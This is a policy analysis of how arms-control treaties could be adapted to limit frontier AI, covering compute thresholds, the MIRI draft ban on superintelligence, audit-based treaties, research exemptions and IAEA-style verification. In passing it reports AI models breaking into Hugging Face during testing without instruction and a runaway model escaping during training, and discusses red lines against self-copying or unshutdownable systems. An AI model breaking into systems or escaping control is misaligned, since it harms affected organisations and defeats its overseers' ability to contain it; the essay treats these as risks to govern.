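Lamberth and Scharre consider the ban on blinding lasers a success so far. The usual explanation is that the ban is narrow and armies have a substitute. A dazzler, which impairs vision temporarily, can stop a driver at a checkpoint about as well as a permanently blinding laser can. The moral reasoning is less convincing, since the laws of war allow a soldier to kill the same person he is forbidden to blind, but states agreed to the ban without resolving that inconsistency.

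The ban on blinding lasers is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. Armies gave up little by accepting it, and because nobody inspects them, outsiders know only that they haven't seen these weapons in use. CNAS suggests that restraint could also collapse quickly, because if ordinary military lasers began blinding people by accident in a major war, armies would probably soon start doing it on purpose.

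The drafting method is still worth copying. Diplomats wrote the ban around a weapon's purpose, so they did not have to predict how lasers would develop. The chemical and biological weapons treaties use a broader version of this approach, the general purpose criterion. But a rule about what somebody designed a system to do can miss abilities that nobody planned. A company can train a model to write and debug software, and the model can become good at breaking into computers as a result. Its developers could truthfully say that they had not specifically designed it as a weapon.

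### Seven targets compared

The research so far suggests five questions to ask about any proposed limit. How much military value would states give up? Can an outsider tell the forbidden thing from a permitted one? How much else would inspectors learn? How many states have to agree? Does the rule draw a clear line that states can keep to under pressure? The table covers the first four questions for four existing kinds of weapon and three possible AI targets. The last column gives a judgement that also takes the fifth into account.

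| Target | Military value | Telling it from permitted versions | Use elsewhere | States that matter | Record or prospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Hard, because the same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material | Narrow | Few | Slower spread, but no disarmament |
| Chemical weapons | Moderate | Hard without inspections | Wide in industry, narrow in armies | Many | A clear ban that most states keep |
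| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Very hard | Wide in medicine and industry | Many | A clear ban with weak checks, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Fairly easy in use, hard in storage | Wide for other lasers | Few in 1995, more now | Good so far |
| AI that can launch nuclear weapons without human approval | Low for most states | Very hard from outside | Narrow | Nine | Good for a promise, poor for inspection |
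| AI that can hack well-defended systems without human help | Very high | Very hard, because defenders use the same skills | Wide | Few now, more later | Poor for a ban |
| General-purpose AI as a whole | Very high | No agreed line | Very wide | Most | Very poor |

The ban on AI launch decisions has the best chance of the three. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A rival probably couldn't check what software another country had put in its command system. But this matters less than usual, because no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war by accident, so each has its own reason to keep the promise whatever its rivals do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts the night in 1983 when a Soviet computer reported five incoming American missiles.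 Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided it was a false alarm. Satellites had detected sunlight on clouds, which the system reported as missiles.

Hacking ability fails almost every part of the test. Armed forces and spies want it, companies need it to find flaws in their own software, and it comes with general skill at programming. In *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero recommend limiting behaviour instead. They point to the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, which left both countries free to keep their hackers.

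That approach works only for attacks that somebody orders, and OpenAI didn't tell its models to break into Hugging Face. A treaty would do better to set containment standards like those about 400 scientists proposed in October 2026, because no state gains when another country's model escapes. Governments would also give up much less under such standards than under a ban on the ability itself.

CNAS compares a ban on all military uses of AI to asking nineteenth-century states to fight without any product of the industrial revolution. Under such a ban, nobody could have said whether a civilian railway that carried troops was a violation. Those states did agree on rules about particular industrial products, such as expanding bullets and poison gas. A limit on very large training runs would be closer to those rules. It would do better than the last row because its target is physical and within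 reach of few countries, although the military value would still be very high.

### The case against the nuclear analogy

Critics usually focus on the comparison between AI and nuclear technology because AI executives such as Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a model. Some of the critics' arguments have weakened more over time than others.

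The most common objection to using a weapons treaty as a model is that AI is software. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that arms control has relied on tests, quantities or uses that other states can see. Outsiders can't see a program running, and no one can recall a model once it is public. Meta tried to restrict access to its LLaMA model in 2023, but it soon leaked onto an internet forum. Freely downloadable models are still only months behind the best private ones.

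Training an AI model is easier to control than copying one, because training takes so many chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that chips are still not like uranium. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, but engineers can partly make up for weaker chips with better algorithms. Smugglers have also taken many advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually match the foreign firms that now dominate chip production.

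The chip bottleneck still exists in 2026, but it weakens as the computing needed for a given task falls. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the computing needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a task would need only a sixteenth as much after three years. Chip controls can delay the spread of frontier abilities, but they can't keep an ability scarce for decades the way controls on nuclear material have.

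Governments built the nuclear bomb, but private companies build most AI. Klyman and Piliero report that firms produced 51 notable models in 2023 and governments produced two. This makes enforcement harder, but a treaty is still possible. The Chemical Weapons Convention already covers private factories, and the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier of AI, so a government that can regulate a few dozen chemical plants can regulate them too, if it wants to.

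A more serious problem is that AI changes faster than treaties can be negotiated. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles took seven years to negotiate. Seven years before 2026, the best-known language model was GPT-2, which often struggled to stay on one subject for a whole page. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison made this objection in 2023, and Fujimoto and Benz, who defend the nuclear comparison for military AI, accept it. A treaty written around the details of current models would be out of date before it took effect. But even a temporary limit can be worth having. The naval treaties that began in 1922 held back an arms race for 14 years before Japan let them lapse.

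The economic objection has grown stronger. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and a country can do without it. AI now helps run businesses, laboratories and armies, and governments expect much of their future growth to come from it. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) attributes the vast investments of the United States and China to AI's potential to increase a state's power. In Scharre and Lamberth's terms, this makes a limit on AI less desirable, and better inspection technology cannot change that.

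How much less desirable depends on how valuable it is to be ahead, which is disputed. AI Frontiers argues that even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. If so, a cap on the largest models would remove only the last part of AI's value, making it easier to accept than nuclear disarmament. But if the first country to build superintelligence gained a lasting advantage, the leader would have little reason to stop, while the others would have strong reason to want a limit. Daley concludes that even an agreement to report large training runs makes sense only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. The superpowers' nuclear treaties rested partly on each side's knowledge that the other could destroy it, and the United States and China so far have nothing comparable in AI.

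### No Hiroshima, and no clear line

Critics also say that leaders agreed to control nuclear weapons because they had seen Hiroshima, and that AI has caused no such disaster. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich finds this too simple. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation*, she points out that states took more than a decade after the war to create the IAEA. Several of the people involved didn't believe they could stop the bomb from spreading at all. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima.

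Early bans support Röhrlich's point. States have agreed to ban nuclear weapons on the seabed and in orbit, military bases on the moon, and blinding lasers in war, all without a disaster first. But they had little use for most of these things at the time. A shared catastrophe may matter most when a rule would make states give up something they badly want, as limits on frontier AI would.

The OpenAI incidents of 2026 gave regulators something specific to prevent. But they didn't kill large numbers of people, and they haven't led Washington and Beijing to a shared view of the risk. Regulators can't count on the next incident to do so either, because a disaster in one country might persuade its rival to speed up AI development.

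The other supposed contrast is how clearly peaceful uses can be separated from military ones. Klyman and Piliero write that nuclear technology has hard lines between the two, since a country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade. But the same AI system can help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. Röhrlich replies that most nuclear crises have been arguments about where the line was. Diplomats, lawyers and engineers negotiated that line over many years.

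That is true, and it weakens the claim that a technology must come with a clear line between safe and dangerous uses. But the nuclear negotiators could work with uranium enrichment, which inspectors can measure. Power reactors usually run on uranium enriched to about 5%, and bombs generally need about 90%. Nobody has yet found a number that separates a safe AI model from a dangerous one, and training compute is only a rough substitute.

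The Biological Weapons Convention may be the treaty that most resembles an AI ban. Fujimoto and Benz say it lacks formal inspections because many governments and companies do biological research, laboratories all over the world can do it, and most of it has peaceful uses. All three reasons also apply to AI. Anyone who cites the convention as proof that states can ban a dangerous technology should also mention that its members have failed for decades to agree on how to check compliance.

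### Using an analogy without copying it

Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, thinks that arguments over whether AI resembles nuclear weapons miss much of the comparison's value. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works on what nuclear history can teach us about AI and found that many used the comparison in ways that don't depend on a close resemblance.

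Nuclear history can supply concepts, warnings and ambition. Theories of deterrence and arms races give people precise terms for describing a rivalry, including how it differs from the Cold War. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite extreme secrecy, so an AI lab shouldn't count on keeping its methods secret until it has made them safe. In 1946 the United States formally proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The plan failed, but it shows that serious governments can consider ideas that would normally sound absurd.

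This is a good answer to critics who reject the comparison as soon as they find a difference. Learning that the IAEA's methods may not suit software is useful, and it has led some researchers to focus on chips instead.

But Hatz's three uses depend on resemblance more than she acknowledges. The warning about spies applies only if AI secrets are at least as easy to steal as the design of a bomb. Borrowed concepts can also bring assumptions with them. Some strategists have adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter one another from seizing a decisive lead by threatening to sabotage the leader's AI projects. The similar name makes this arrangement sound more stable than anyone has shown it to be. Nuclear deterrence worked partly because each side could see an attack coming and was sure it could retaliate. With AI, a country might not notice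 a rival's breakthrough until too late, or might mistake ordinary research for one.

Hatz included only works that set out to learn about AI from nuclear history, and she left out those that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. That is reasonable for a survey of lessons, but her 43 works can't show how often the analogy misleads people, because researchers who thought it useless had little reason to write such a study. She acknowledges other limits, including that there has been only one nuclear age and it can't be rerun.

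Ambition is the least useful of the three once negotiations start. A minister who knows the history of one bold proposal may be more willing to consider another, but that history doesn't help a drafter decide which computers to count or which experiments to forbid. A drafter is better off borrowing separate parts from several treaties and testing each one. For example, the laser ban's focus on purpose might suit a rule about nuclear command but would do little to limit a training run.

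## Defining what is forbidden when a technology has many uses

The drafters of an AI treaty have to define what it forbids. If the definition is too narrow, states can build something just outside it, and if it is too broad, it covers hospitals, universities and video games. Diplomats have faced the same problem with chemicals, germs and missiles, and most proposals for AI reuse one of their solutions.

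### How weapons treaties draw the line

Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but it also killed soldiers at Ypres in 1915. A treaty on chemical weapons therefore has to prohibit attacks with chlorine while still allowing waterworks to use it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Under Article II, any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has only types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, a term unrelated to general-purpose AI. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention uses the same method for germs and toxins.

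The criterion covers weapons that nobody has invented yet. In 2022 the chemist Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported using a drug-discovery program to search for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and many that were not on any list. A state that made any of them as a weapon would already be breaking the Convention.

The weakness is that inspectors can't see intentions, so they rely heavily on quantity. A laboratory with a few grams of nerve agent may be testing an antidote, but one with several tonnes is not. Quantity is a much less useful guide for germs, because a small sample can grow into a large stock within days.

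The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore adds three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, and each state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with more industrial uses. The schedules determine what states declare and what inspectors check, but they don't define what is forbidden. For example, chlorine is not on any of them, but using it as a weapon is still illegal.

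Members can update the schedules without renegotiating the treaty. A change that the governing council recommends passes unless a member objects within 90 days, in which case all the members decide. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury the year before. The poisoning already breached the treaty, but states did not have to declare those chemicals until the schedules included them.

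Other treaties ban a named item or set a numerical limit. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Nobody has to argue about intentions under such rules, but states put their effort into whatever the limit doesn't cover. The 1922 naval treaty capped a cruiser at 10,000 tons without limiting how many each navy could have, and the navies raced to build cruisers of almost exactly that size.

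A general purpose criterion for AI would forbid anyone to hold a model except for peaceful purposes. It would cover a state that trained a model to attack power stations, whatever methods it used. The number of copies a state held would not help prove a violation, because a single copy is enough and more cost almost nothing. The criterion also would not cover a company with honest intentions whose model escapes, which is what many supporters of a treaty worry about most.

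### Bans on uses

The best-known campaign for AI prohibitions is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the UN in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award winners. They want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it.

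The campaign offers examples without endorsing any particular line, and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some of its examples forbid uses, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, social scoring, mass surveillance, and passing a chatbot off as a human. The organisers report that the same six areas of concern came up at every workshop they held, among them loss of control, hacking and mass manipulation. This is agreement about which subjects matter, but states that all worry about mass manipulation can still disagree about whether a government's own propaganda counts.

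The EU AI Act is an example of a ban on particular uses. As adopted in 2024, its Article 5 prohibits eight practices. For example, a company may not collect face images indiscriminately from the internet to build a recognition database, or sell software that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions. The manipulation ban covers software that has this effect as well as software designed to have it, so a company can't escape the ban by arguing that it had a different purpose in mind. The largest fines are €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

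Most of these bans depend on the setting. Software that reads people's emotions is legal in a video game but illegal in an office or a school, unless it is used for medical or safety reasons. Anyone who sold the Stanford team's stress sensor to European employers would probably have to rely on that exception.

Bans on specific uses leave the technology available for everything else and don't go out of date when it improves. But none of the eight practices covers a break-in that nobody ordered, like the one at Hugging Face.

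### Bans on capabilities

The campaign's other examples concern what a system can do or how it behaves. They would prohibit systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without permission, systems that nobody can shut down once people lose control of them, and systems that help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The ban on self-copying covers both development and deployment, but the one on help with weapons of mass destruction covers only deployment. A company could therefore train a model able to explain how to make a nerve agent, and let only its own staff use it.

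A standard can also depend on conditions outside the model. One suggested limit on hacking would prohibit systems that find and exploit new software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. If defenders became slower, a legal model could become illegal without being changed.

The draft treaty in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, goes furthest. It bans the development and use of artificial general intelligence, defined as human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. That may have looked distant in 2023, but by late 2026 a lawyer could make a good case either way on whether several models on sale meet the definition, because the draft specifies no tasks and no test.

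Even if the diplomats agreed on a test, developers would often learn only after training a model that it broke the rule. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains that the tests are also immature. Small changes in wording can alter a model's score considerably, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The paper also discusses the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. Righetti would design tests by starting from evidence that would convince a sceptical minister, such as a controlled trial of whether novices could do the work with the model's help.

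Governments have so far endorsed the idea of capability limits without choosing any. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders called for a possible new UN institution that would bring states together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the statement does not specify the thresholds, is not binding, and was signed by neither the United States nor China. The organisers deliberately did not ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

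In November seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a text in Paris committing them to plan ways of interrupting their models. This commitment resembles the red line on systems that nobody can shut down, but the French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026)). Later that month António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries for a global framework on AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The red-lines campaign's deadline is the end of this December, but governments are still some way from drafting a treaty.

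### Limits on computing power

Because capabilities are hard to define and predict, most draft treaties limit training compute instead. Developers can estimate compute before a run starts, it rises roughly in line with a model's ability, and it depends on chips that outsiders can count. Like the limit on nuclear tests, a compute limit doesn't require anyone to prove intent.

The proposed thresholds vary enormously. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements have generally set lower thresholds than national laws. However, crossing a low threshold often triggers something milder than a ban.

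| Law or proposal | Operations | What applies above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft treaty | 10²¹ | Developers must show that they follow safety rules |
| | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Tolga Bilge's draft treaty | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may develop the model |
| | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra safety duties, because the law presumes "systemic risk" |
| Sanders–Casar bill, House version | 10²⁵ | Halt until a new department has staff and rules |
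| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ | Safety duties |

Even the unit of computation needs a definition. An operation on low-precision 8-bit numbers takes much less computation than one on 32-bit numbers. Miotti's draft counts 32-bit operations, but it is unclear how to convert the lower-precision operations that companies now use into that unit.

### The draft ban on superintelligence

The most detailed text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet want such an agreement.

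Article I forbids members to develop superintelligence or permit activities that "materially advance toward" it. The second prohibition is necessary because nobody knows how close to superintelligence a developer can safely get. In an earlier talk on the draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog.

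Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that, so the article adds a presumption that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the draft's limits is trying to build superintelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats suspicious stockpiles in a similar way, where an amount that a permitted purpose can't explain counts against the holder. Tonnes of sarin are good evidence of a weapons programme, but a company that trains a large translation model without permission may only want to sell translations.

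Article IV bans any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs above 10²² need advance approval, for which the developer has to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the operations it will use. Developers may also use only techniques on an approved list in these runs. This reverses the logic of the chemical schedules, because any technique not on the list is forbidden. Smaller runs are exempt from these requirements. The treaty's technical body can make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the 10²⁴ limit.

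The ban's limit is deliberately lower than the amount of computation companies had already used to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall those models, so they instead limit further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations.

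Article IV of the MIRI draft limits each training run but has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could train an existing model in a hundred runs of just under 10²² operations each and never need approval, although the total would be nearly ten times the limit for existing models. The EU AI Act counts the cumulative computation used to train a model, and the MIRI draft should do the same.

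Article V requires any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. This threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running efficiently would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster below the threshold could train a small model but would need years to train a forbidden one. The earlier version that Scher described in August 2025 set the threshold at eight chips.

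Article VIII restricts research, which no weapons treaty has done on this scale. It covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- ways of spreading training over many sites, or of getting round the limits on computing power;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Officials would classify each project as controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring, or prohibited. Nobody could fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

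That last condition requires officials to foresee what an idea will lead to. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper that tested it mainly on machine translation. Under Article VIII, the paper would have looked like applied research. Safety work can be just as hard to classify. Researchers who wanted to make models follow human preferences developed the feedback training that later made ChatGPT useful enough to sell.

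The draft allows a quick response to such surprises. Under Article III, the head of the technical body can immediately change the computing limits or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China, the two founding members of the governing council, both accept it. Article XIII lets officials test newly trained models to see whether the limits are still low enough. The Article III process is much faster than amending the chemical schedules, but it gives one official temporary power over which experiments are legal worldwide.

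### A threshold that triggers an audit

Scholefield, Martin and Barten instead use a compute threshold to trigger audits. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which their paper develops, a developer that crosses the threshold can continue but must accept audits. Members halt training only when public safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable. The institutes would test the model during development, at intervals they approve, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and risk management procedures. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it would not exempt an international laboratory.

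The MIRI draft would forbid a developer from training a model that needs 4 × 10²⁴ operations, while the conditional treaty, if its threshold is below that level, would allow the training as long as the auditors find nothing alarming along the way.

A badly chosen threshold does less harm under the conditional treaty than under a ban. If a ban catches a harmless model, the world loses the model, whereas an unnecessary audit takes some money and time. Governments can therefore set a low threshold for audits. Scholefield and colleagues don't propose a figure and would let the safety institutes choose and revise it.

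But the treaty's effect then depends on the audits and on who bears the burden of proof. The proposal requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and it requires a pause if they determine that it does. With today's tests, the institutes will be unable to establish either for many models. A treaty has to specify what happens to those models, because if it doesn't, a developer with a billion-dollar training run under way will assume it may continue. Training should stop at the next checkpoint until the institutes are convinced. That rule would make the treaty considerably stricter than its name suggests, though still less strict than MIRI's.

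The conditional treaty also covers fewer problems. The Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the treaty's three drafters work, designed it mainly to prevent loss of control and set aside mass unemployment and extreme inequality. Scher and colleagues argue that their long halt would also give governments time to deal with such problems.

### The exemption for research

The binding rules that governments have adopted mostly exempt research. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

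The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, opened for signature in September 2024. It does not cover national defence. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

There are good reasons for these exemptions. The AI Act is mainly a product safety law, and an unfinished product usually harms nobody. Scientists often can't say what a project will produce, so requiring them to prove it safe in advance would stop a lot of harmless work. Universities would suffer more than large companies, which have lawyers. Researchers also need to create and study dangerous behaviour in order to prevent it. Even Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", and Scher considers checking compliance with them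 a weak point of the plan.

The argument holds only if danger begins when a product reaches customers, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the company's runaway model of September 2026 was still in training. The EU's exception for real-world testing probably wouldn't cover such cases, because it concerns planned tests outside the laboratory and these incidents were unplanned. The Council of Europe's wording is better because it is based on the testing's possible effects, but it is meant to protect human rights and democracy and wasn't written with computer break-ins in mind.

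A company could also keep its best model internal and use it to develop the next one. It is unclear whether the AI Act would cover that model, because the Act's preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to its duties, but the Act exempts anything not yet on the market or in service. A treaty should settle this question, since companies already keep their strongest models private.

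Supporters of research restrictions can cite two American precedents, but neither is very encouraging. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government, and courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. Until 1996 the United States also controlled the export of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, which held back companies and academics but didn't stop the mathematics from spreading.

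A better exemption would depend on scale instead of on how finished a product is. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a laboratory may make up to 100 grams a year of Schedule 1 chemicals for medical or other research without declaring it, while larger amounts need official approval. Both draft bans also set a threshold. Miotti's leaves training below 10²¹ operations unrestricted, and MIRI's does so below 10²². Most university projects would fit under either limit, but a frontier lab would exceed both even if it never planned to sell the result.

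### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

If an exemption or a ban is based on a fixed limit on computing power, it permits more capable models every year because training keeps getting more efficient.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a model needs *k* times the permitted amount today, and training efficiency improves *g*-fold each year. After *t* years the model needs only *k*/*gᵗ* times the permitted amount. It fits under the limit when *gᵗ* equals *k*, which gives

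*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*.

Scher and colleagues use a *g* of 3, from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a model that needs ten times the limit becomes legal after ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in late 2026 would fall below the Sanders–Casar bill's threshold around the start of 2029.

Ho's team found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, but the data were consistent with anything from 5 to 14 months, which puts *g* between roughly 1.8 and 5.3. The data end in 2023, before AI systems did much of the research themselves, so *g* may well now be near the top of that range or above it.

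| Yearly gain in efficiency | Model needs 3 times the limit | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 11.5 years | 24 years | 48 years |
| 1.8-fold | 1.9 years | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 3-fold | 1 year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 5.3-fold | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |

The top row shows why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training. If the research restrictions cut progress to 10% a year, a limit that would have lasted two years would last 24. Without them, officials would have to keep tightening the definition of a suspicious cluster. After two years at *g* = 3, the 16 chips that once needed two years to train a forbidden model could train an equally capable one in under three months. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

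Progress is also uneven. Ho estimates that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals 1.8 years of ordinary progress at *g* = 3. If a limit had a tenfold margin, a second invention of that size would use up most of it, and ordinary progress would use up the rest in about three and a half months.

The obvious remedy is to lower the limit regularly. Miotti's draft has members review it at least once a year. At *g* = 3, a limit that was right at one annual review would be three times too high by the next. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who research compute thresholds, have suggested revising them as often as every couple of months, which would keep the error to about 20%. No assembly of nearly 200 governments could work that fast, so a technical body would need the power to revise the limit, as in MIRI's draft.

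An audit threshold may need to move in the other direction. Frontier companies also use more computing power every year, so a fixed threshold catches more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Regulators will want to raise it if they aim to examine only the most advanced systems, but they have to lower it if they aim to prevent a particular level of ability. Treaty drafters should state which aim they have, because otherwise companies will ask for increases to keep audits focused on the frontier while the danger from models below the threshold grows.

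Two techniques let developers get around a training limit without inventing anything new. One is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek described training a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, produced mostly with its much larger R1. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems from a hard mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead trained the same base model directly by reinforcement learning.

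This took very little computing. Training uses roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word. If the average example had 5,000 tokens, each pass through the examples needed about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a tenth of the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval. That figure excludes the operations used to train R1. The EU AI Act handles this somewhat better, because its preamble counts the computing that developers use to generate synthetic training data. But it would count only the computing used to produce R1's answers, not the far larger amount used to train R1. A treaty could close the gap by counting training on a stronger model's answers as further training of the stronger model, although a developer could then hide where its data came from.

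The other technique is to spend computing power after training. A model that reasons for longer, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer, can match a larger model that answers at once. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count this computing power. MIRI's draft doesn't count it, because it defines training to cover only work that changes a model's parameters.

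That choice depended on the models of the time. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models didn't obviously seem to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that a treaty would also need to control the running of models once some could automate much of AI research. Teams of AI agents now complete whole research programmes, so that condition has been met, or nearly met, about a year after the draft appeared. Article VIII would already make it illegal to use such agents to develop better training methods. To enforce it, inspectors would have to tell that work apart from ordinary programming on the same chips, and the limit of 10²⁴ operations wouldn't help them do so.

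## Checking that states comply

A government that gives up large training runs will want to know whether its rivals have given them up too. Weapons inspectors have been checking compliance with arms treaties for more than half a century. They have been good at checking what a state declares but much worse at finding what it hides. Inspectors under an AI treaty would have to do both.

### A bomb's worth of material

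Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that have no nuclear weapons must tell the IAEA how much nuclear material they hold and where it is. Each plant keeps accounts of the material that comes in, goes out and remains. Inspectors compare these accounts with what they can count, weigh and sample, and they leave cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved anything.

Measurements are never perfect, so the agency has to decide how large a gap matters. It uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The IAEA safeguards glossary lists this as 8 kilograms of plutonium. For uranium, it lists 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs rely on, if the uranium is enriched to 20% or more, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 if it is less enriched. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI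 Treaties*, critics think a bomb could need as little as an eighth of these amounts.

Inspectors also have to find a loss before the state can turn the material into weapon parts. The glossary estimates that this conversion takes 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. An older edition of the IAEA glossary sets the normal detection goals at one month, three months and one year, respectively. A state that took metal the day after an inspection could therefore finish the parts before the next monthly visit, which is one reason the agency also visits at random times.

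Inspectors can't measure every container precisely, so they pick some at random. Suppose a state has taken a little material from one container in 20 in a large store. The chance that *n* randomly chosen containers all look normal is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 10% at 45 containers. The agency aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material. Large processing plants are harder to check. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, then 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, could go missing each year without exceeding the measurement error.

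As far as anyone knows, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity from a plant under these safeguards. States that wanted a bomb built secret plants instead. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to making one. Some of the work had gone on in buildings next to the ones the IAEA was inspecting, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, a history of the reforms that followed.

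The inspectors had very little power to look for undeclared sites. Baker reports several explanations: the negotiators of the original agreements expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought most countries could not build everything a bomb required, and believed governments would never accept wider access.

The IAEA's members adopted a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. A state that accepts it has to declare more, including factories that make enrichment equipment but hold no uranium. With some exceptions, inspectors can also take environmental samples anywhere in the country at 24 hours' notice. Through such sampling, inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, and the government struggled to explain them.

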